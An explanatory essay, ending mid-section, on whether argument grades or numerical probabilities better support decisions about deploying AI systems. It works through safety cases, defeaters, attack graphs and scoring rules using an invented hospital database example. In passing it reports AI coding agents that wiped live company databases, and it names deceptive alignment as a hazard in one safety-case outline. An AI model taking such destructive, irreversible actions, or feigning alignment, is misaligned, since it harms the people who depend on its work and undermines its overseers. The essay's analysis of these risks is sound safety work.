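# Argument strength and numerical probability in judging whether an AI system is safe

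## The decision and the two ways of stating uncertainty

Someone judging whether an AI system is safe enough can state their uncertainty as argument strength or as a numerical probability. They can set out the reasons for and against and grade how well those reasons support the conclusion, or they can estimate, as a number, how likely the system is to do harm. Doctors, weather forecasters and intelligence analysts faced the same choice long before AI developers did, and much of the evidence about it comes from their fields.

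The judgment informs a decision, usually about whether to release a system to users or put it to work on real tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a "go/no go" choice that a board of directors or a regulator makes after reading a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In practice there are more than two options. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), deployment decisions also settle how and under what conditions a developer releases a system. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models, requires developers who sign it to act if they judge a model's risks unacceptable. They must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risks again before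 going ahead.

When an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, asks permission for a single action, the person in charge can likewise allow the action, refuse it, restrict it, or test further before deciding.

### An invented example

As an example of the decision, suppose an AI agent asks to run an automatic clean-up of a hospital's appointment database. In 400 test runs, it caused no harm and had one near miss. The live data differ somewhat from the test data. If the clean-up goes wrong, staff can restore the database from backups in two hours. The hospital would gain 1 unit of value from a good run and lose 499 from a harmful one.

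Similar accidents have happened. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reported that the coding agent Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds. Three months later, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), on the Russian site SecurityLab, described how Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for the test one and destroyed it. The backups restored only part of the data. Nobody can be sure of the hospital's "two hours" either until someone has tried a full restoration.

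### Hazard, harm and risk

A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour that could lead to *harm*, which is the damage itself, such as patients missing treatment because their appointments have vanished. At the hospital, the difference between the live and the test data is a hazard even if it never causes harm. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, look for hazards in a system together with its surroundings, as engineers of aircraft controls do. Their example is an aircraft that pitches down without a command. The surroundings matter at the hospital too, because the same clean-up program would endanger no appointments if it ran on a spare copy of the database that no one uses.

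*Risk* covers both how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The EU's AI Act defines it this way, and many engineers multiply the two. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that "hazard", "risk" and "confidence" have different specific meanings in different professions, so people from two fields can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it.

*Argument strength* is how well the stated reasons support a claim, given as a grade, a ranking or a verdict instead of a probability. A reviewer who calls the case for the clean-up "adequate" has stated an argument strength. A *probability of harm* is a number from 0 to 1 for how likely a defined harm is within a defined period or number of uses. The period or number of uses matters because, for a system that runs every night, a probability of 2% per run is a much greater risk than 2% per year.

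A *decision threshold* is the probability of harm above which the person in charge should refuse. In a sketch of a safety case, offered only as an illustration, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has a yearly probability of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This example has the parts a usable threshold needs: a number, a period and a described harm. A *verbal probability* is a word or phrase for likelihood, such as "unlikely", with or without an agreed numerical range.

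### How likely the harm is, and how sure one is of the claim

People in this field often confuse the probability of harm that a claim asserts with *confidence in the claim*, which is how sure someone is that the claim is true.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference with a weather forecast. Safety cases tend to end with a flat statement such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which leaves the reader unsure how far to trust it. A forecast of sunshine all day tomorrow leaves the same doubt. Suppose the forecaster has been wrong on one in twenty of the days for which they promised sun. If that record is a fair guide to the future, the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident in the forecast". The 95% describes the forecasting process and the reasons behind it, rather than tomorrow's weather.

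The analogy is slightly too simple, though. When the claim is "it will be sunny", being 95% confident in it is the same as giving sunshine a probability of 95%. But a claim can itself contain a probability, such as "the chance of rain tomorrow is at most 10%". The forecaster's confidence in that claim is a separate quantity from the 10%. Tomorrow's weather will not settle whether the claim is true, since rain sometimes falls on days when its chance was 10%.

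Safety claims can take this second shape. Barrett and colleagues give the pattern of a claim that puts a ceiling, in per cent, on the chance that cyber misuse will cost more than a stated sum of money or number of lives. A developer can therefore choose between a very strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk at all, which is hard to support, and a weaker claim with a number in it, which may earn more confidence. They write the relation as

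$$P_{dss} = f(P_c, P_{conf})$$

where $P_{dss}$ is the belief that the deployed system will be safe, $P_c$ is the probability of safety that the claim asserts, and $P_{conf}$ is the confidence in the argument for the claim. At this point they leave the function $f$ open, and for good reason. If a reviewer is 90% confident that the probability of harm is below 1%, there remains a 10% chance that it is higher, and the reviewer has not said whether "higher" means 2% or 60%. A decision-maker who hears only one of the two figures, or who hears both without knowing what happens if the claim is false, cannot work out how dangerous the system is.

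Strong evidence for a hazard can also go together with a small probability of harm. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same category, "carcinogenic to humans". Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) point out in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* that the agency does this because it judges the evidence of a link equally suggestive for both. The category does not indicate how much cancer either one causes, and it has thoroughly confused the public. People can just as easily make the reverse mistake with AI. A weak argument that a system is safe may only mean that nobody has tested it much, which is a good reason for caution but does not show that harm is likely.

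ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sets for all US intelligence analysts, tries to keep confidence and likelihood apart by forbidding analysts to state both in the same sentence. The rule has not worked very well. NIU (2024), a research note from the US National Intelligence University that dates from 2019, describes analysts and readers who still confuse the two. It attributes the confusion to the fact that the same things (good sources, sound assumptions) raise or lower both. In its invented examples, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes sense when held with moderate confidence, but "almost certainly will invade" is nonsensical when held with low confidence. This seems right, because calling an invasion almost certain already vouches for the evidence, and an analyst who distrusts the evidence should have given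 a more middling probability. Confidence and likelihood are therefore distinct, but an extreme value of one limits the other.

### From a list of reasons to a single number

Few people state uncertainty purely in numbers or purely in words. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a research review, notes that even "a 30% probability" joins a number to a word. Signatories of the EU code promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm, yet they may report the result as just "moderate", as "unlikely" paired with "high" impact, or as a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) asks AI models to play the person responsible for a deployment. Success earns points, failure after launch loses them, and delay or cancellation earns nothing. The model may inspect a safety report before it proceeds. The prompt gives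 the chance that such a report contains real problems as a percentage, but describes the seriousness of those problems in words.

Van der Bles and colleagues list nine ways of stating uncertainty about a fact, a number or a theory, from a full probability distribution, the most precise, to a flat denial that any uncertainty exists. They treat grades for the quality of the evidence separately, as "indirect" uncertainty. A safety decision may draw on both kinds. The table puts six forms in order, with real examples mostly from their collection.

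| Form | Example | Can one compare it with a decision threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| List of reasons | The written justification that signatories of the EU code must give for going ahead with a model | No |
| Graded argument | "Sufficient evidence of carcinogenicity in humans" | Only if the rule for deciding is also in grades |
| Word | A historian finds it "not very likely" that a man was master of theology by 1431 | Only after the reader has guessed a number |
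| Word with a numerical range | "Unlikely", meaning 20–45%, in US intelligence reports | Yes, unless the threshold falls inside the range |
| Interval | A probability between 0.999994 and 0.9999999 that a skeleton from a Leicester car park is Richard III | Yes, unless the threshold falls inside the interval |
| Point probability | A 12.3% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years | Yes |

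Entries further down the table are easier to compare but give the reader less of the reasoning behind them. A patient who hears "12.3%" doesn't know which facts produced the figure. A point probability can also seem more precise than the knowledge behind it justifies, which is one reason to prefer an interval.

Agreed ranges also cause difficulty because they differ between institutions. "Likely" means 66–100% in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 55–80% in American intelligence reports. The lowest band in the intelligence scale, "almost no chance" or "remote", covers 1–5%, so the scale has no phrase for the one-in-ten-million threshold in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues.

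### What "better decisions" could mean

Whether one way of stating uncertainty leads to better decisions depends on what "better" means. It could mean at least four things: more accurate judgments, better choices, more agreement between judges, or reasoning that others can check.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished the quality of a forecast (how well it matches what happened) from its value (how much it helps someone who has to act). He also asked for consistency, meaning that forecasters should report what they really believe. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, gives examples of how quality and value can differ. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but helps almost nobody. A computer model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the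 wrong spots scores badly, yet a forecaster who has to issue a public warning may still find it very useful. Similarly, a more accurate probability of harm may not help the hospital decide, because it changes the choice only if it moves the estimate across the decision threshold.

In a television documentary that van der Bles and colleagues quote, Barack Obama recalled how intelligence officers had judged whether Osama bin Laden was in the compound in Pakistan that US forces later raided. Some put the chance at 30 or 40%, others at 80 or 90%, and Obama told them that "this is basically 50–50". The numbers exposed a disagreement that the word "possible" might have hidden, but they didn't show who was right. Judges can also agree closely and all be mistaken, which is why *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), which examines a scale for grading the quality of American intelligence reports,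 assesses the scale's reliability and validity separately. The scale is reliable if raters give the same report much the same score, and valid if the score measures what it is supposed to measure.

Checkable reasoning matters most when someone has to answer for the decision afterwards. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that documents written with AI can look coherent when no person involved understands them. They want decision-makers to show, in a form an auditor can examine, that they can explain the case for a system, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. They have not yet tried the tests they devised for this, so it is unknown whether such a demonstration improves decisions. ODNI keeps clear argumentation and accurate judgment as separate standards because good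 reasoning can lead to a false conclusion, and an accurate judgment may be a lucky guess that no one can examine.

Studies of these questions seldom measure all four. Forecast verification has traditionally concentrated on accuracy and skill, while researchers working on rating scales have to check agreement first. A result that favours numbers or arguments on one measure may therefore not hold on another.

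## How an argument-based judgment is built and weighed

An argument-based judgment starts with a list of reasons, which someone then has to combine into a grade or a verdict. The usual methods for combining them can give different answers from the same facts. One of the most carefully worked-out methods is the "logic of argumentation" that John Fox, Paul Krause and colleagues developed in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, for computer programs that advise doctors and toxicologists.

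### Claims, grounds and signs

In ordinary logic a correct argument proves its conclusion, and a second proof adds nothing. Fox, Krause and Elvang-Gøransson (1993), in *Argumentation as a General Framework for Uncertain Reasoning*, wanted arguments that could also merely support a conclusion or cast doubt on it. They write each argument as three items, which a program derives from a database of facts and rules:

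$$\text{Database} \vdash (\text{Sentence}, \text{Grounds}, \text{Sign})$$

The sentence is the claim. The grounds are the facts and rules that the argument uses, and the sign shows whether the argument supports or opposes the claim, and how strongly. In their example, a doctor has reason to believe that a patient has cancer (the sentence) because she is elderly and has recently lost weight, a classic pattern in advanced cancer (the grounds). The sign could be a plain "+", for support.

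The most detailed of their non-numerical scales has four signs: "++" for an argument that establishes the claim, "+" for one that supports it, "−" for one that opposes it and "−−" for one that rules it out. An argument with several steps is only as strong as its weakest step, so an otherwise conclusive argument only supports its claim if one of its rules is uncertain.

The program then combines all the arguments about the claim, which Fox and colleagues call aggregation. At its simplest, this means counting the arguments, subject to a few rules. Adding a supporting argument may never lower confidence in the claim, and adding an opposing one may never raise it. A conclusive argument outweighs any number of inconclusive ones. Suppose the database holds that cells normally stop growing at some point (+), that tumour cells are cells (++) and that tumour cells do not stop growing (++). For the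 claim that a tumour cell will stop growing, the program finds one supporting argument and returns "1". For the claim that it won't, the program returns "++".

The "1" doesn't account for any of the arguments on the other side. Fox and colleagues call this a defect and avoid it by totalling the arguments for and against separately, then comparing the totals. Someone choosing among several options, such as allowing, restricting or refusing an action, would do this for each one.

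The signs can also be numbers. If the patient's age supports cancer with strength 0.7 and the weight loss supports it with strength 0.5, a rule from the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli gives a combined strength of $0.7 + 0.5 - (0.7 \times 0.5) = 0.85$. Fox and colleagues made up these figures. The formula holds only if the age and the weight loss are independent.

### Cancer risk without reliable numbers

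Problems with the numbers used in earlier programs partly motivated this work. MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections, attached "certainty factors" to rules taken from experts. *The use of expert systems for toxicology risk prediction* (Parsons and McBurney, 2003) reports that these factors turned out to be internally inconsistent. Later methods corrected the mathematics but still needed a source for their probabilities.

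For most chemicals, no numerical estimates of cancer risk were available. Krause, Fox and Judson (1995), in *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?*, quote an estimate that scientists had tested only 7,000 of more than five million known substances for causing cancer, and had definitely linked thirty to cancer in humans. Most of the tests use animals at high doses, so toxicologists have to extrapolate from high doses to low ones and from rats to people. Different curves fitted to the same data give low-dose risks that differ by many orders of magnitude. For aflatoxin, a poison found in peanuts, two models with respectable theoretical support differ by a factor of 40,000. A British government committee therefore declined to support the routine use of numerical risk estimates for chemical carcinogens.

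Krause and colleagues give an example of how even an accurate count can mislead, though they don't object to numbers in general. Residents think a road is dangerous, so they keep their children away from it. The death rate stays low, and the local authority, which judges the road by its death rate, does nothing until a child dies.

*Truth or Consequences* (McBurney and Parsons, 1999) lists twelve inferences between the results of a typical animal experiment and the claim that a chemical causes cancer in humans at a given dose. They include inferences from the dose given to the dose that reaches the organ, from genetically similar laboratory animals to more varied ones, from animals to humans, from large doses to small, from a pure substance to the mixtures people encounter, and from the whole population to an individual. Inferences from one species to another can fail. Formaldehyde, for example,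 caused nasal cancers in rats but not in mice, and studies of people who worked with it found no significant increase in nasal cancer.

Only one of the twelve inferences, from the sample of animals to the population they came from, is statistical, and it is the only one whose error rate anyone can calculate. A 95% confidence interval from such an experiment therefore covers only that step. This is a strong reason to write the steps down, although it doesn't show that a grade for the whole chain will be more accurate than a number. The hospital's 400 test runs have the same limitation. They can be used to estimate statistically how further runs on the test data will go, but not whether the results will carry over to the live data.

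Krause and colleagues put the method into a prototype program called StAR. The user draws a chemical's structure, and the program searches it for fragments that toxicologists associate with cancer. If it finds one, it builds arguments for and against there being a real danger in the circumstances. For aniline and guinea pigs, it found a suspicious fragment and evidence that fatty tissue would easily absorb the chemical, but the animals' bodies were unlikely to convert it into a form that causes cancer directly. StAR rated the danger "equivocal". With a lower value for absorption, it would have rated it "improbable". Judson, Marchant and Vessey later applied a new version of the approach in DEREK for Windows, a program that predicts whether chemicals are toxic (*Using Argumentation for Absolute Reasoning about the Potential Toxicity of Chemicals*, 2003).

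StAR had no rule for turning "equivocal" into a decision. Krause and colleagues meant it to help scientists choose which chemicals to investigate next, not which ones to allow onto the market. Using it to decide whether to deploy an AI system would go beyond that purpose.

### A verbal scale defined by arguments

Most research on phrases like "likely" assumes that they stand for ranges of probability. Krause and colleagues describe a scale that instead defines each word by the arguments available. Morten Elvang-Gøransson had worked out the scale with two members of that group.

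| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Open | Someone can state the claim; there may be no argument about it at all |
| Supported | An argument for it, possibly from data that contradict each other |
| Plausible | A consistent argument for it; there may be one against it as well |
| Probable | A consistent argument for it and none against it |
| Confirmed | As for "probable", and no consistent argument against any premise used |
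| Certain | True by logic alone, whatever the facts |

A claim with one weak reason in its favour is "probable" here if nobody has looked for a reason against it, and it drops to "plausible" when somebody finds one. The word "probable" therefore doesn't imply a probability above one half. Krause and colleagues admit they did not know whether ordinary readers would understand the words as intended. A hospital manager would probably need a copy of the table to do so.

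### Which arguments stand

Some objections are aimed at a particular argument, and if they succeed, that argument should no longer count. Counting and grading don't capture this, because both treat an objection as one more item on the other side. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung dealt with such objections by ignoring the content of arguments and looking only at which ones attack which. One can draw these attacks as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

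An argument falls if some argument that still stands attacks it, and it stands if all its attackers have fallen. The procedure starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, which stand. Whatever they attack falls, and any argument whose attackers have all fallen then stands. These steps repeat until nothing changes. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else breaks the tie, the cautious version of Dung's method leaves both undecided. Fox and colleagues published a very similar rule two years before Dung's, but theirs also took strength into account, so a plain "−" argument could not rebut a "++" one.

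*Determining Error Bounds for Hypothesis Tests in Risk Assessment* (McBurney and Parsons, 2001) contains a small invented debate that works this way. The debate uses a scale much like the one above, but with "accepted" at the top, for a claim whose argument has an answer to every attack.

One participant argues that a chemical causes cancer in humans because it does so in rats. Nobody has replied yet, so the claim is "probable". A second participant objects that the human body produces the chemical naturally, and that natural body chemicals do not cause cancer. The claim falls to "plausible". A third points out that rats also produce the chemical naturally, and it still gives them cancer. This defeats the objection, and the claim becomes "accepted". That label is stronger than the original "probable", which seems right because the claim has now survived an objection.

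### Counting the doubts that remain

Another tradition measures support for a claim by the doubts that reviewers have eliminated. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) traces it to Francis Bacon and the modern philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, and applies it to claims about software. If reviewers have found $n$ reasons to doubt a claim and eliminated $i$ of them, its "Baconian probability" is $i|n$, read as "$i$ out of $n$".

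Despite its name, this is not a probability or even a fraction. An ordinary probability of zero means the claim is never true, while $0|n$ means nobody has yet removed any of the doubts. A claim and its opposite can therefore both score zero, as they should when nobody has investigated either.

Eliminative argumentation turns this idea into a procedure. Reviewers look for three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate them with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A *rebutting* defeater attacks the claim (Tweety is a penguin). An *undermining* defeater attacks the evidence (Tweety is a bat). An *undercutting* defeater attacks the step from the evidence to the claim (Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is too young to do so).

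Their longer example is the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. The evidence is a design review that found no ambiguity and logs that show no user errors. The reviewers ask whether the experts reviewed the current design, whether the review was competent, whether the logs were accurate, whether there were enough trials, whether the users were typical, and whether the conditions were typical. They remove four of these six doubts, which gives 4|6, and are left with the doubts about the users and the conditions.

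Goodenough and colleagues care much more about those two doubts than about the six. They also hold that a successful test means nothing until one knows which doubt it removes. On this view, the hospital's 400 harmless runs together remove one doubt, that the agent fails often on the test data, rather than counting as 400 pieces of support. They do not reduce the doubt about the live data.

### How a safety case arranges its reasons

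A safety case usually starts with one top claim, such as "this system is safe enough for this use". Its writers divide it into smaller claims until they reach ones that evidence can support directly. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing such cases, rectangles hold the claims, circles hold the evidence, and each arrow means roughly "because". A defeater can attach to any claim, piece of evidence or arrow.

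Methods differ in how much a defeater weakens a case. Under Assurance 2.0, a method for building such cases, an unresolved defeater leaves the claim it touches and every claim above it unsupported. Barrett and colleagues explain that the case is incomplete until its writers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Certus* (2025), which describes a language for grading confidence in these arguments, lets belief in a defeater vary by degree, so a doubtful defeater lowers confidence in the claim without eliminating it. The Assurance 2.0 rule is harder to ignore, but it treats trivial and fatal defeaters alike until someone refutes or accepts them.

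British regulators have decades of experience with safety cases, which the nuclear industry introduced formally in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say they think AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system retires. AI safety cases mostly argue, just before release, that tests have found nothing dangerous in the finished model. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

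Feakins and colleagues also criticize a published template that cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but gives no argument for why that evidence is enough. Some AI researchers count only catastrophes as harm, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a system with a badly specified goal then becomes a hazard only when the harm is that large. They also warn of "paper safety", where a case exists to approve a decision already made.

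Their own outline starts from the claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two dangers, help with weapons of mass destruction and "deceptive alignment" (roughly, a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims). It calls for evidence on each from development, deployment and the period after release.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers can usually predict the effects of changing a wing, while AI developers often can't predict the effects of changing a model's training. The safety argument for an AI system therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished system. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods in safety engineering to work poorly for such systems, and they don't show that cases built their way lead to better decisions. But their advice to remove a hazard before trying to reduce its risk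 is useful at the hospital. Someone writing the case just before the run would cite the 400 tests, while someone writing it from the beginning would ask why the agent needs permission to delete appointments at all, when it could mark them for a person to delete.

### The hospital example, weighed in several ways

Suppose the claim is that the hospital should allow the clean-up tonight. Three reasons support it: no test run caused harm, staff can restore the database in two hours, and a good run is useful. The near miss counts directly against it. Each supporting reason also faces an objection. The live data differ from the test data, which weakens the evidence from the test runs. Nobody has tried a full restoration, which weakens the point about restoring the database. And a gain of 1 does little to justify a run that could lose 499.

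| Way of weighing | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Count the direct reasons | 3 for, 1 against | Allow |
| Count the objections as well | 3 for, 4 against | Refuse |
| Graded signs | Reasons on both sides, none conclusive: "plausible" | None; investigate further |
| Attack graph | All three supporting reasons fall; the near miss stands | Refuse |
| Doubts removed | 0 out of 4 | Not yet |

The first two rows differ because a list of pros and cons has no column for objections to a reason, so the reviewer must leave them out or count them as reasons against. In the second count, the gain of 1 and the loss of 499 cancel out because each counts as one item. Graded signs would give a firm answer if one reason were conclusive. For example, if the hospital had a rule that no program may change live records before a rehearsal on a full copy, the rule would count as a "−−", and the number of reasons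 on the other side would not matter.

The attack graph is the most informative of these because it shows what would change the verdict. Suppose staff rehearse the clean-up on a copy of the live data and nothing goes wrong. That defeats the objection to the test record, but the test record and the near miss now attack each other, and the cautious rule leaves both undecided. If engineers then find and fix the cause of the near miss, the test record is accepted and the verdict becomes "allow". The Baconian score would then be 2|4, and a strict safety case would still require somebody to refute or formally accept the other two doubts.

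The five results, and every row of the table, would be the same with 40 or 40,000 test runs instead of 400, unless a reviewer chose to give 40,000 runs a stronger sign. Leaving out the number of runs is a serious omission for a decision in which one harmful run cancels the gains from 499 good ones.

### Four weaknesses and the replies to them

The easiest way to win a count of arguments is to give the same reason several times. If the hospital's agent had been tested in four batches of 100, its supporters could list four reasons instead of one, and the score of 3 to 4 would become 6 to 4. Defenders of the method reply that only independent arguments should add strength, and that a reviewer can check for independence by reading the grounds attached to each argument. Here, all four batches rely on the assumption that the test data resemble the live data. In an attack graph, listing them separately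 adds no strength, because the objection to that assumption defeats all four at once. This reply is good when the author has written down the shared assumption, but it does not help when testers unknowingly copied the same faulty sample for two sets of tests that look separate.

There is also no set rule for how many weak reasons outweigh one strong one. The four signs settle the matter only when an argument is conclusive, and few arguments about new technology are. McBurney and Parsons acknowledge that their cancer debate treats all arguments equally, although in most real fields some deserve more weight. They point to American guidelines that rank human evidence above animal evidence, and to formal methods that can include such rankings. Krause and colleagues prefer to show readers all the arguments and let readers weigh them.

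Crude weights may also be good enough. Parsons, Fox and Coulson, in *Argumentation and risk assessment*, describe a program called RAGs that adds up points for and against a woman's having a raised genetic risk of breast cancer. It put patients into the same high, medium and low categories as Cyrillic, a program that calculates the probability. That is encouraging, but the rules in RAGs came from an expert in a field with good statistics on how the disease runs in families. The designers of a points system also have to choose numbers for how much each argument counts relative to the others. Nobody has comparable statistics for choosing those numbers when judging whether an AI agent is safe.

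Goodenough and colleagues accept that doubts can go on forever, and say that this disturbs most people when they first meet the idea. Their answer is to stop when no further doubt is credible and to mark that point on the diagram, so that a later reviewer can see where the questioning ended and disagree. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists these marks, called "argument terminators", among the five basic components of an eliminative argument. An author can easily inflate the score from 4|6 to 40|42 by inventing 36 silly doubts and removing them all, so Goodenough and colleagues tell readers to look at the doubts that are left.

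McBurney and Parsons offer a mathematical reply. Suppose a claim is "accepted" at some moment, and the probability of new information arriving later is below $\varepsilon$. Then, under some assumptions about when one checks the claim's status, the probability that it will still be "accepted" in the end is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The result is sound but not much use here, because somebody has to supply $\varepsilon$, and people turned to arguments because they lacked numbers of that kind.

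The verdict also depends on who lists the reasons for and against. A developer who wants to release a system will think of reasons in its favour more readily than reasons against it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the method, recommends searching for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards, partly to counter this bias. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests writing a counter-case to try to refute the claim.

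*Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) goes further and proposes a debate that anyone may join. Any participant may challenge a claim, its grounds, the inferences behind it or the strength assigned to it. Whoever made the claim must then give the argument for it, and may withdraw or narrow the claim. Open debate makes the result depend less on one person's list of doubts, but it can't raise a doubt that nobody has thought of. Before thalidomide went on sale, its makers tested it on animals and people, none of them pregnant, presumably because no one had thought that the drug might be dangerous in pregnancy. A numerical estimate based on the same trials would also have left out that danger.

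## How a probability of harm is produced and used

An estimate of the probability of harm usually starts with how often similar things have gone wrong for any reason, so it can account for dangers nobody has listed. A drug company that knew how often new medicines had later turned out to be harmful would have had grounds for caution about thalidomide, even if nobody there had considered its effects during pregnancy. Adjusting the frequency to a particular case takes several more judgments.

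### Estimating the hospital's risk

The estimator must first define the event and the period, for example that tonight's run makes at least one patient miss treatment. "The clean-up goes wrong" would be too vague, because people could disagree about whether a near miss counts. A wider event, such as the agent deleting any appointment by mistake, would be more likely but far less harmful, so the loss of 499 would no longer apply.

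The next step is to estimate the *base rate*, the frequency of such events in the past. The hospital has no record of live runs, and 400 test runs without harm don't mean that the probability is zero. The one near miss is more informative because it suggests that the agent makes a serious error in about 1 run out of 400, or 0.25%.

A serious error doesn't always lead to harm, so the estimator breaks the path to harm into stages and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The figures below are illustrative. The estimator triples the error rate for the best guesses and multiplies it by six for the pessimistic ones, to allow for the difference between the test and the live data.

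| Stage | Best guess | Pessimistic guess |
|---|---|---|
| The agent makes a serious error on the live data | 0.75% | 1.5% |
| Nobody stops it before appointments vanish | 50% | 80% |
| Staff fail to restore the appointments in time | 20% | 50% |
| All three (multiplied) | 0.075% | 0.6% |

The two results differ by a factor of eight, so the estimate has to account for both. If the estimator is 70% sure of the best guesses and gives the pessimistic ones 30%, the probability of harm tonight is the weighted average, $0.7 \times 0.075\% + 0.3 \times 0.6\%$, or about 0.23%. This is about three times the best guess because the pessimistic case contributes 0.18 of the 0.23 percentage points.

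### Where the threshold comes from

If the hospital allows the run, it gains a benefit $b$ with probability $1-p$ and suffers a loss $L$ with probability $p$. If it refuses, it gains and loses nothing. Allowing the run is better on average when

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{b}{b+L}$$

With $b = 1$ and $L = 499$, the threshold is 1/500, or 0.2%. The best guess of 0.075% is below it, but the average of 0.23% is above it, so the hospital should refuse. The average is the right figure for a single decision because it accounts for every way the harm could happen, including the possibility that the best guesses are wrong.

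The spread is useful instead for deciding whether to find out more first. Suppose a rehearsal showed that staff fail to restore the appointments only 5% of the time. The two results in the table would fall to about 0.02% and 0.06%, both well below the threshold. The run would then be worth about 0.84 units on average, so a rehearsal that costs much less than that is probably worth trying.

Doctors have used the same rule for decades. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described a *treatment threshold*, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient without further proof. The threshold depends on how much treatment helps people who have the disease and how much it harms people who don't. Unlike the hospital, which acts when the probability of harm is low enough, the doctor acts when the probability of disease is high enough, because treatment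 benefits people who are ill.

The rule assumes that refusing the run causes no loss. If refusing means staff must do the clean-up by hand, a loss of 1 unit, the threshold doubles to 0.4% and the hospital should allow the run. So two people who agree on the probability can still disagree about the decision because they value the outcomes differently.

### Checking probabilities against outcomes

Once outcomes are known, anyone can check a set of probabilities against them. *Calibration* is how closely the stated probabilities match the frequency of events. When calibration is good, about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability happens. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines the two. It is the average squared difference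 between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better.

Suppose three reviewers each judge five AI agents, one of which goes on to cause harm.

| Reviewer | Probability for the harmful agent | Probability for each of the other four | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 20% | (0.64 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.16 |
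| Ben | 60% | 10% | (0.16 + 4 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.04 |
| Carla | 0% | 0% | (1 + 4 × 0) / 5 = 0.20 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, since one in five of the agents she put at 20% caused harm, but her forecasts have no discrimination and couldn't have helped the hospital decide which agent to refuse. Ben's discrimination is perfect, but five cases are too few to judge his calibration. Carla was right about four of the five agents but has the worst score, because squaring the difference penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

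The Brier score is a *proper* scoring rule, which means that reviewers expect their best score when they state what they really believe. If a reviewer believes the probability is $p$ but states $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The reviewer can change only the term $(q-p)^2$, which is smallest when $q = p$. A reviewer who believes the probability of harm is 30% expects a score of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting zero. If the score used the absolute difference instead of its square, the same reviewer would expect 0.42 for reporting 30% and 0.30 for reporting zero, so reviewers would do best by reporting zero for any harm they thought less likely than not.

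A proper scoring rule helps only if reviewers care about their scores. A developer who earns far more from a release than from a good forecasting record still has a reason to understate the risk. The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. A reviewer who believes the hospital's risk is 0.1% but states 1% would put the decision on the wrong side of the threshold, yet would expect to worsen the score by only 0.00008. For harms with no track record, there are no outcomes to score forecasts against.

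### A model of ransomware attacks

In December 2025, researchers mostly from SaferAI applied the same steps to the misuse of AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) uses it to build nine models of cyberattacks. Each model estimates the expected damage per year, in dollars, by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

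A scenario consists of a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Combining existing lists of the three gives 560 scenarios. Murray and colleagues kept nine, after dropping those that were rare, implausible or nearly duplicates, and those where they expected AI to make little difference.

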